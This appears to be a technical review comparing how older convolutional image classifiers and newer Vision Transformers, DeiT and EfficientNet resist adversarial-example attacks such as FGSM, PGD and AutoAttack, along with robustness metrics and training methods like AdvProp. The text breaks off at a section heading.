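# Adversarial attacks on Vision Transformers, DeiT and EfficientNet compared with older convolutional classifiers

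## The models, the attacks and the measures of robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it, although a person would label it as before. Much of the early work on adversarial examples used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across the image. Vision Transformers have competed with CNNs since 2020, and CNNs have also changed a good deal in that time. Whether the newer models fail as easily as the older ones depends partly on which models one compares and how one counts a failure.

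Studies usually test models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. Many also use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and images of 32×32 pixels. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly.

### Eight architectures, 2012 to 2022

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, which began the modern line of convolutional classifiers. AlexNet had five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and was trained on graphics processors. It correctly labelled 60.3% of the test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, well above earlier methods. Its first layer used large 11×11-pixel filters. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*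 (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) replaced large filters with 3×3 ones throughout. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same area as one layer of 7×7 filters, but they need 27C² weights instead of 49C², where C is the number of channels, and apply three nonlinear steps instead of one. The resulting networks, known as VGG, have up to 19 layers with weights.

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher ImageNet error than a plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%) and did worse even on the training images. Their remedy, ResNet, uses shortcuts that add each block's input x to its output F(x). If a block isn't needed, training can push F towards zero, and the input passes through almost unchanged. With shortcuts, the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%, and the team went on to build a 152-layer network.

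EfficientNet is a CNN too, which is easy to forget when a paper lists it beside transformers under "modern architectures". Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used an automated search to find a small base network, B0, and then enlarged it in depth, width and image resolution together, with a single number φ setting the scale:

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ, where α · β² · γ² ≈ 2

Width and resolution are squared because doubling either one quadruples the computation. Each unit of φ therefore roughly doubles the computation. A small grid search gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. B0 reaches 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly more than ResNet-50, with a fifth of the parameters. B7, the largest of the original family, reaches 84.3%, but it uses images 600 pixels wide, while most of its rivals use 224.

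With the Vision Transformer (ViT), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, gave up convolution. ViT cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector called a token, adds a learned code for its position, and puts one extra "class token" in front. Layers of self-attention then update each token with a weighted sum over all tokens:

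Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three linear transformations of the tokens, and d is the length of a query or key. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more weight that other token gets. Any patch can therefore affect any other from the first layer on, whereas a 3×3 filter reaches only neighbouring positions. At the end, the model predicts the label from the class token. ViT's drawback is that it has to learn from data the spatial relations built into convolution. ViT-H/14 (size "Huge", patches 14 pixels wide) reached 88.55% after pre-training on a private Google collection of about 300 million images, while ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet alone, reached only 77.9%.

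Much of that weakness came from training. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT-B, which has the architecture of ViT-B but is trained with a different optimiser, schedule and data augmentation. With heavy augmentation, such as blending pairs of training images or erasing random rectangles, it reached 81.8% with ImageNet as the only data. Results depend strongly on these choices, and a different optimiser in the main training phase lowered the figure to 74.5%. An optional variant adds a second extra token that learns to reproduce the labels of a "teacher" network, a procedure called distillation, which raises DeiT-B to 83.4%. The teacher was a CNN. Plain DeiT-B disagreed with that CNN on 13.3% of images and the distilled version on 10.2%, so a study that uses a distilled DeiT to represent transformers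 is using one that behaves slightly more like a CNN.

The computation needed for attention among all patches grows with the square of their number. In *Swin Transformer*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) confined attention to windows of 7×7 patches and shifted the windows by about half their width in every second layer so that information could pass between them. The patches start at 4×4 pixels, and deeper layers merge them step by step, much as a CNN shrinks its grid. A 224×224-pixel image starts with 3,136 patches, so comparing each patch with the 49 in its window instead of all 3,136 reduces that part of the computation by a factor of 64.

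In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt by changing ResNet-50 one design choice at a time to resemble Swin, without adding attention. They first changed only the training recipe, which raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, or 2.7 points of the eventual 5.9-point gain. Changes to the architecture, including a first layer that cuts the image into patches, 7×7 filters and fewer activation functions, then raised accuracy to 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for the similarly sized Swin-T.

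The parameter counts below come from the papers that introduced each model, except for ResNet, where they follow Touvron and colleagues.

| Model | Year | Family | Parameters, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | CNN | 60 |
| VGG | 2014 | CNN | 138 (VGG-16), 144 (VGG-19) |
| ResNet | 2015 | CNN | 25 (ResNet-50), 60 (ResNet-152) |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | CNN | 5.3 (B0), 66 (B7) |
| ViT | 2020 | Transformer | 86 (B), 307 (L), 632 (H) |
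| DeiT | 2020 | Transformer | 5 (Ti), 22 (S), 86 (B) |
| Swin | 2021 | Transformer | 28 (T), 50 (S), 88 (B), 197 (L) |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | CNN | 29 (T), 50 (S), 89 (B), 198 (L), 350 (XL) |

Comparing old models with new ones is therefore different from comparing CNNs with transformers, because EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are newer models but also CNNs. ResNet-50 and a pre-trained ViT-L/16 differ in mechanism, size, training data and training recipe, so a difference in robustness could come from any of these. Comparing DeiT-S with ResNet-50 at least keeps the size similar, and comparing Swin-T with ConvNeXt-T keeps both the size and most of the recipe similar. All the accuracies above are for undefended models, which were trained in the ordinary way.

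### Adversarial examples, formally

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public ranking of defended models, give the standard definition. Write an image as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1; a colour image of 224×224 pixels has d = 150,528. Let y be the correct label and f(x) the list of scores that the classifier assigns to the classes. A perturbation δ succeeds if

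argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

In words, the top score goes to a wrong class, and the size of the change stays within ε, the perturbation budget. The altered image must also remain a legal one, with no value below 0 or above 1. Two ways of measuring size dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

An L-infinity limit caps the change to each value in the image, so the attacker can alter every value by up to that amount. An L2 limit caps the overall length of the change, which can be spread thinly across the image or concentrated in a few pixels. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

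The definition assumes that the perturbation is too small to change the image's true label, and researchers set the limit, ε, by convention. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. The definition excludes a conspicuous sticker on a road sign, as well as fog and blur, which no attacker has optimised.

### Gradient attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss J, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. An attacker with access to the network can run the same machinery on the image and ask how each pixel value should change to *raise* the loss. The list of answers is the gradient of J with respect to x. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient once:

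x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

θ denotes the network's weights. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel value, up or down, and the attacker moves every value by the full ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step.

The attack uses the signs of the gradients because of the L-infinity limit. If the loss is close to linear near x, a change δ raises it by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at value i. With each δᵢ limited to ±ε, the sum is largest when every δᵢ has the sign of its gᵢ, and it then equals ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. Even tiny gradients add up over many values. If they average 0.001 in size over 150,528 values, a budget of 4/255 raises the loss by about 2.4, which for the usual cross-entropy loss cuts the probability of the correct class to about a tenth of its previous value. The 2014 paper took the success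 of such a crude method as evidence that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable.

FGSM was built for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and it makes no attempt to find the best perturbation. Real loss surfaces bend, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits to Madry and colleagues, takes many short steps of size α and returns to the permitted region after each:

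xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π denotes projection onto the set of images within ε of the original. Under L-infinity, this means clipping each value to its permitted interval; under L2, it means shrinking any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. PGD usually starts at a random point in this set, chosen by adding to each value a number drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε.

A single colour value shows the difference. Let it be 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 4 levels, and let the gradient there be +0.0003. FGSM ignores the 0.0003, keeps the plus, and sets the value to 124. A PGD run might start at random from 122.5 and take steps of 2 levels. The first step leads to 124.5, which is outside the interval from 116 to 124, and the projection brings the value back to 124. In the next round the gradient may have turned negative, because the other 150,527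 values have moved as well, and the value then drops to 122. FGSM has no chance to make that correction. (Had the original value been 253, the budget would allow 257 but the image format would not, and clipping would stop it at 255.)

PGD still leaves the step size and the number of steps to whoever runs it, and poor choices make a weak attack. AutoAttack, the standard test for ranking defended models, has no such settings to tune. Croce and colleagues list its four parts:

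1. PGD with automatic step sizes and the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which does not change when a model multiplies all its scores by a constant.
3. The targeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation leading to a wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores and no gradients.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

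### What the attacker sees

Every attack described so far except Square Attack uses the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. The setting is called white-box if the attacker has the weights and black-box otherwise. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares three quite different situations that the term black-box covers.

In a score-based attack, the model returns its confidence in each class for every query. For a photograph of a dog, it might return 0.71 for dog, 0.22 for wolf and lower values for the other classes. The attacker changes the image a little, queries the model again, and keeps changes that shrink the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, which is 0.49 in this example. When the margin reaches zero, the label is about to flip. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only the label "dog", so small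 changes don't show whether the attacker is making progress. The attacker therefore typically starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original photograph for as long as it stays misclassified.

A transfer attack needs no answers at all. The attacker takes another model trained for the same task, the surrogate, computes a perturbation on it with PGD or a relative of PGD, and applies the result to the target:

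x* = x + δ(f′), where f′ is the surrogate and f the target

Transfer attacks work because different networks often make the same mistakes. How often they do depends on the pair of networks, so a transfer result is hard to interpret if the surrogate is not named. Some surveys use "black-box" only for query attacks and list transfer attacks separately, while Zheng and colleagues count both as black-box.

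### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack works. The two don't always add up to 100%, because papers differ on which images they count.

Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 80%, and an attack leaves 200 of those correct. Robust accuracy is 200/1,000, or 20%. The attack has fooled the model on 600 of the 800 images that it had right, a success rate of 75%. One converts between the two with

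robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

which here gives 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, start only from correctly classified images, and on their count the same model has a robust accuracy of 200/800, or 25%. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, define success as any change in the model's prediction, over all images. If the attack also turns 180 of the 200 initial mistakes into different mistakes, their success rate is 780/1,000, or 78%. As they point out, success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only for a model with perfect clean accuracy.

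Newer models usually have higher clean accuracy, which can raise their robust accuracy even when they resist an attack no better than older ones. If an attack makes both ResNet-50 (76.2% clean accuracy) and EfficientNet-B7 (84.3%) misclassify half the images they had classified correctly, their robust accuracies are 38% and 42%. The four-point difference comes entirely from the difference in clean accuracy.

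### Budgets on one scale

Authors write the L-infinity budget either as a decimal or as a fraction with denominator 255, the maximum pixel value in an 8-bit image.

| Budget | On the 0–1 scale | In grey levels | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.26 | Tests at very small perturbations |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 4 | ImageNet ranking of Croce and colleagues |
| 0.031 | 0.031 | 7.9 | CIFAR-10 tests of Mahmood and colleagues |
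| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 8 | CIFAR-10 ranking of Croce and colleagues |
| 0.062 | 0.062 | 15.8 | ImageNet tests of Mahmood and colleagues |
| 16/255 | 0.0627 | 16 | Earlier transfer study listed by Djilani and colleagues |

The perturbation sizes range from 0.001 to 0.062. A perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level. Saving the picture as an 8-bit file rounds every value to a whole level and erases the change, so the attack works only if the attacker can feed numbers straight into the network. A perturbation of 0.062 is about four times the 4/255 allowed in the ImageNet ranking, and a model that fails almost completely at 0.062 may still classify some images correctly at 4/255.

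A fixed L2 budget allows less change per pixel in larger images, so L2 budgets are not directly comparable across input sizes. The CIFAR-10 ranking allows an L2 length of 0.5, which is enough to change each of the 3,072 values in an image by about 2.3 grey levels, or a single value by half the full range. Changing every value by 4/255 produces an L2 length of 6.1 in a 224-pixel image and 16.3 in the 600-pixel images used by EfficientNet-B7.

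### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Strictly, a model is robust on an image if *no* perturbation within the budget changes its answer from right to wrong. Checking this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently in general. An attack tries only a few perturbations. If one succeeds, the model is not robust on that image, but if all fail, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low.

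Measuring robustness with FGSM alone can be very misleading. At a budget of 0.062 on ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 60.9% under FGSM for BiT-M-R152x4, a very large ResNet pre-trained on extra data, and 11.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The larger network's accuracy was about five times as high under FGSM, but both networks scored 0.0% under PGD.

Some defences make robustness harder to measure by spoiling the gradient without removing the weakness. A model that rounds its input to a few coarse levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow, even where adversarial examples lie close by. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude models with zero gradients from their ranking, along with models that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. They also encourage outsiders to design attacks against particular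 entries. Certification methods instead prove that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. This gives a lower bound on robustness, but the bound is often far below the true figure, especially when certification was not part of the model's training.

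## What attacks on AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet showed

Researchers learned most of the basic facts about adversarial examples between 2013 and 2018 by attacking AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and other networks of that period. Those results remain the baseline for judging Vision Transformers. EfficientNet appeared in 2019, and researchers have attacked it in far fewer studies.

### The first adversarial examples

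Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned a common assumption: if a network labels an image correctly, it will give the same label to any image that looks almost identical. They searched for the smallest perturbation r that makes a classifier f return a label l of the attacker's choice:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

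Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in the label l. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimisation method, and searched for a value of c at which the network gave the chosen label. This is now called a targeted white-box attack.

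In the best-known examples, AlexNet labelled photographs correctly, then labelled them all "ostrich" after changes that a person can hardly see. Across 64 examples, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, or about 1.7 grey levels. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes, even when it is much larger, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

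The 2013 experiments also gave the first evidence of transfer. Of the adversarial digits computed for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, 20.3% also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units. In the other direction, 6.6% did. Larger random noise (0.1) fooled neither network. Some examples fooled networks trained on a completely separate half of the training data, so the weakness can't come only from chance in one training run. None of the networks in these transfer tests was convolutional, and the team had only first impressions of AlexNet to suggest that CNNs would behave the same way.

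*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed both the networks' vulnerability and the transfer of attacks between them to excessive linearity. Both papers also reported that training on adversarial examples reduced errors on ordinary digits. In the 2013 experiment, a small network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Training on adversarial examples did not reduce errors on ordinary ImageNet images until 2019.

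### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers in 2018

Accuracy on ImageNet rose quickly after AlexNet. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, wanted to know whether the newer classifiers had become easier to fool. They compared 18 models from seven families, including AlexNet, two VGGs and three ResNets. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to 82.7% for NASNet, which came out of an automated search. For each model they took 1,000 validation images, left out those that it misclassified, and ran four white-box attacks:

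- FGSM, the single-step attack.
- Iterative FGSM, which takes T steps of size ε/T and is a close relative of PGD.
- The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for a small L2 perturbation.
- EAD-L1, a variant of C&W that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes.

The C&W attack minimises

λ · h(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖₂², where h(x, t) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ )

Here x₀ is the original image, t the target label, and Z the list of scores before the network turns them into probabilities. h is positive while any other class scores higher than the target. It becomes negative when the target has the highest score, and stops falling when the target's margin over the next class reaches κ, so a larger κ requires a more confident misclassification.

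With κ = 0, C&W and EAD-L1 succeeded almost every time on almost every model, and iterative FGSM was nearly as effective, so success rates couldn't be used to rank the models. Raising κ, the lead in score that the wrong class must reach, produced differences, but they were misleading because networks produce scores on different scales, and a lead of 40 is harder to reach on some than on others. At κ = 40, C&W almost never succeeded on one of the MobileNets, although other measures placed that network among the easiest to fool.

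Su and colleagues therefore measured how large a perturbation each model needed before it failed. For every image, they used binary search over the attack's settings to find the smallest distortion that still fooled the model. They also used CLEVER, a method that estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example from the gradients around an image, without running an attack.

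AlexNet, the least accurate of the well-known models, needed the largest perturbations, and NASNet, the most accurate, was the easiest to fool. For targeted attacks with a random target, they fitted

L-infinity distortion = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

The formula gives a distortion of 0.038, or nearly 10 grey levels, at AlexNet's accuracy of 56.9%, and 0.011, or about 3 grey levels, at NASNet's 82.7%. Halving the error rate lowers the distortion by about 0.02 (2.9 × ln 2 × 10⁻²), more than half of AlexNet's 0.038. The fits for L2 distortion and CLEVER scores had the same form.

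The trend remained when the comparison was limited to the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly. This addresses the possible objection that a more accurate model is otherwise tested on more of the difficult images, which may lie closer to a wrong label.

The same study tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of different models. Adversarial examples from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best, whichever attack had produced them. Su and colleagues suggested that VGG's plain stack of convolutions contains what the other networks have in common. Examples from most other networks worked mainly within their own family, where the rate was close to 100% for DenseNets, ResNets and VGGs under iterative FGSM. Transfer was also uneven between directions, with examples from VGG-16 fooling Inception-v2 far more often than the reverse. The study's budgets for iterative FGSM were 0.1, 0.2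 and 0.3, or roughly 25 to 77 grey levels, far more than the 4 to 16 usual in later work.

VGG is no longer the best surrogate. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 models under a newer transfer attack, and ConvNeXt produced the most transferable examples, ahead of VGG.

### Whether the trade-off held

Su and colleagues fitted the 2018 formula to only six of their 18 models, those that no other model beat on both accuracy and robustness, so it describes only the best combinations of the two. Low accuracy alone did not make a model robust. A MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy, close to AlexNet's, was among the most vulnerable networks in the study. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks took slightly larger L-infinity perturbations to fool. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters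 more for robustness than size.

The formula also cannot hold for models much more accurate than those it was based on. It gives a distortion of zero at an accuracy of about 88%, and the L2 version does so at about 85%. Classifiers have since passed both figures, but it always takes some distortion to make a classifier mislabel an image it had classified correctly.

The comparison of 18 models also did not isolate the effect of design, because the networks differed in training recipe and input size too. For *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures themselves with nearly the same recipe: 100 passes through ImageNet, the same simple augmentation and the same learning-rate schedule, with one optimiser for CNNs and another for transformers. In most families, larger networks were both more accurate and more robust. Two large CNNs, WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, had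 almost the same accuracy and number of parameters, yet under PGD at half a grey level one withstood 36.6% of attacks and the other 23.7%. Changing only the optimiser for a MobileNetV3 raised both its accuracy, from 69.2% to 73.6%, and its robustness to PGD, from 11.4% to 21.6%, which a strict trade-off between the two would rule out.

The evidence from the 55-model comparison is mixed. Among undefended models, some of the more accurate ones, such as Swin-B, lost accuracy faster as the perturbation budget grew, which fits the 2018 pattern. Among adversarially trained ResNets, however, clean accuracy rose from 67.0% for ResNet-50 to 72.4% for ResNet-152, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 34.1% to 46.7%. Adversarial training itself lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 on the full validation set from 75.9% to 66.1%.

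Training a given CNN to resist attacks lowers its accuracy, but more accurate networks are not always easier to fool. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) presents the 18-model results as support for a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It reuses the 2018 measurements, so it does not confirm them independently.

### Direct attacks on EfficientNet

Direct evidence on undefended EfficientNets is thin. The 18-model study came too early to include them. The 55-model comparison of 2023 had three VGGs and several ResNets, but no EfficientNet. Where EfficientNet does appear in an attack study, it is mostly a target, and usually one row or one curve among dozens. (Smooth adversarial training has also produced defended EfficientNets, which belong with the other defended models.)

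The most systematic white-box results come from Tang and colleagues, who included EfficientNet-B0 to B4, the five smallest models in that family. Their L-infinity budgets were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. In most families robustness rose with size, but in EfficientNet it fell from B0 to B4 under L-infinity PGD. Under L2 and L1 limits (an L1 limit caps the sum of all changes), the larger EfficientNets were more robust.

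Tang and colleagues suspected the input size, which grows with the network, from 224 pixels wide for B0 to 240 for B1 and 260 for B2. They had some evidence from a separate experiment with "supernets", large trained networks from which one can cut out many smaller ones. They sampled 50 subnetworks from each of three supernets, none of them an EfficientNet, and found that increasing only the input size reduced robustness.

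A linear approximation shows how input size could produce both trends. From B0 to B2 the number of values in the image rises by 35%. Suppose that the gradient at each value shrinks by 20%, because each pixel now covers a smaller part of the object. (The 20% is only an illustration.)

| Limit on the perturbation | What the damage depends on | Change from B0 to B2 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Sum of the absolute gradients | 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08, up 8% |
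| L2 | Length of the gradient | √1.35 × 0.8 = 0.93, down 7% |
| L1 | Largest single gradient | 0.8, down 20% |

Extra pixels are extra opportunities under an L-infinity limit, but under L2 or L1 the attacker has to divide a fixed total among them.

For transfer attacks, the most recent comparison is from 2025. Nakka and Alahi, in *NAT*, used VGG-16 as the surrogate. They trained generators, networks that turn a photograph into an adversarial image in a single pass, and each generator learned to disrupt one of 512 neurons in a middle layer of VGG-16. They first gave all 512 a short training on about 3% of the data, kept the 40 whose images best fooled a DenseNet, and trained those fully. They then tried the images on 41 target models. The EfficientNet among them was EfficientNetV2-M, a medium-sized model from the family's second generation. These are the results for the generator with the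 highest average:

| Target | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.1% | 94.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.1% | 83.6% |

EfficientNetV2-M and ResNet-152 had similar clean accuracy in this test, but the attack fooled ResNet-152 about 31 points more often. AlexNet resisted the attack better than either, as the 2018 results suggested it would. ConvNeXt-B is also a newer CNN, but the attack fooled it considerably more often than EfficientNetV2-M. All four figures come from adversarial examples made using VGG-16 as the surrogate. A network that differs from VGG may resist these examples and still be easy to fool with examples made from its own gradients.

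Much less is known about EfficientNet as a surrogate. Tang and colleagues also tested transfer between architectures. They sorted most of the models into common CNNs, lightweight CNNs and networks without convolution, but did not name EfficientNet in any of these groups.

### AdvProp: adversarial examples as training data

EfficientNet has been more prominent in research that uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on clean images. By 2019, studies on ImageNet had usually found that training on adversarial examples reduced this accuracy. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) began by reproducing the problem in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. EfficientNet-B3 reached 81.7% with ordinary training but only 78.2% when trained exclusively on PGD examples. Training on adversarial images first and clean ones afterwards brought B3 back to about 81.5% and raised the much larger B7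 slightly above its result with ordinary training, so the adversarial images evidently contained useful information.

The team suspected batch normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales each feature by its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. Adversarial and clean images produce different feature statistics. If both kinds share one set of statistics, the estimates fit neither. Their method, AdvProp, gives each kind its own normalisation layers, while the two share all other weights. One training step runs as follows:

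1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack the current network with PGD, using the auxiliary normalisation layers, to make an adversarial copy of the batch.
3. Pass the clean batch through the main normalisation layers and compute its loss.
4. Pass the adversarial batch through the auxiliary layers and compute its loss.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The auxiliary layers are discarded after training, so the finished network is no larger or slower than one trained without them. But with five PGD steps, training needs seven forward and backward passes per batch instead of the usual one: five to make the adversarial images and two to learn from the clean and adversarial batches. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reworked the method to reduce this computation.

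Xie and colleagues tested the result on clean photographs and on three harder collections. ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, and its error score is measured relative to AlexNet's. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered but difficult photographs. Stylized-ImageNet removes the original textures and keeps the shapes. In the table, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for AdvProp.

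| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% → 77.1% | 74.8 (ordinary) | 3.1% (ordinary) | 8.0% (ordinary) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% → 77.6% | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7% → 7.1% | 13.1% → 14.6% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% → 81.9% | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9% → 18.0% | 17.8% → 21.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% → 85.2% | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7% → 44.7% | 21.8% → 26.6% |

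The ImageNet-A column overstates EfficientNet's advantage over ResNet-50, because the photographs in that dataset were chosen from those ResNet-50 gets wrong. The gains from AdvProp don't have this problem, since they come from comparing each EfficientNet with and without AdvProp. They are largest for B7. On clean images, AdvProp raised the accuracy of the larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%.

Small networks did best with weak attacks during training and large ones with stronger attacks. B0 did best at a budget of one grey level, whereas B7 rose from 85.0% at one level to 85.2% at four and 85.3% at six. Separate normalisation also mattered less for larger networks. After training, running clean images through the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones lowered B0's accuracy by 3.4 points and B7's by only 1.9, so the larger network had learned more similar representations of clean and adversarial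 images. B7 gained 0.6 points from training on a mixture of the two without separate layers. The same mixture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points and ResNet-152's by 2.0, while AdvProp raised them by 0.4 and 0.8.

AdvProp may make an EfficientNet more resistant to attacks than an ordinary one, but the paper reports no accuracy under attack. The results on corrupted images can't fill this gap, because a model can get better at resisting attacks while getting worse on corrupted images, or the reverse. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 55 models, adversarial training made ResNet-50 much more resistant to attacks but worse on ImageNet-C. An EfficientNet trained with AdvProp is also deployed with the normalisation layers that processed only clean images during training.

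### Noisy Student: more data and a few attacks

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, did attack their EfficientNets, though only briefly. (The first author is a different Xie.) Their method uses no adversarial examples in training and relies on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs:

1. Train a "teacher" network on the labelled ImageNet images.
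2. Let the teacher predict labels for about 300 million other images, and keep those on which it is reasonably confident, in equal numbers for each class.
3. Train a "student" of the same size or larger on both sets of images, while disturbing its training with noise.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat from step 2.

The noise consists of random changes to the images, dropout, and the random skipping of whole layers. The teacher labels unaltered images, so the student has to reach the same answer from a harder version of each image. Without noise, a student that copied its teacher exactly would have nothing more to learn from the predicted labels.

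The first teacher was EfficientNet-B7. The students were EfficientNet-L2, an enlarged version with 480 million parameters. Over three rounds they reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% accuracy on clean images, compared with 85.5% for the same network trained only on ImageNet. The gains on harder images were much bigger. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 49.6% to 83.7%, and the error score on ImageNet-C, with images 224 pixels wide, fell from 47.5 to 30.0. On ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of slightly changing images, the score for how often the predicted label flips fell from 27.2 to 14.2 at the same image size.

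How much Noisy Student training helped EfficientNet-L2 depended on the strength of the attack. Under FGSM with a budget of 2 grey levels, it raised accuracy by about 11 points. Only about 3 of those could come from better accuracy on clean images, so the network had become harder to fool with a single gradient step. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 16 levels, accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 4.4%, and a stronger attack could lower that 4.4% further.

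Xie and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers with those in other papers, because their network took 800×800-pixel images. Such an image has 1.92 million values, almost 13 times as many as a 224×224-pixel image, so attacking a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels is a different problem even with the same budget. The experiment compares two training methods for one very large EfficientNet, so it can't show whether EfficientNet is more or less robust than ResNet or VGG.

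## White-box attacks on undefended ViT and DeiT

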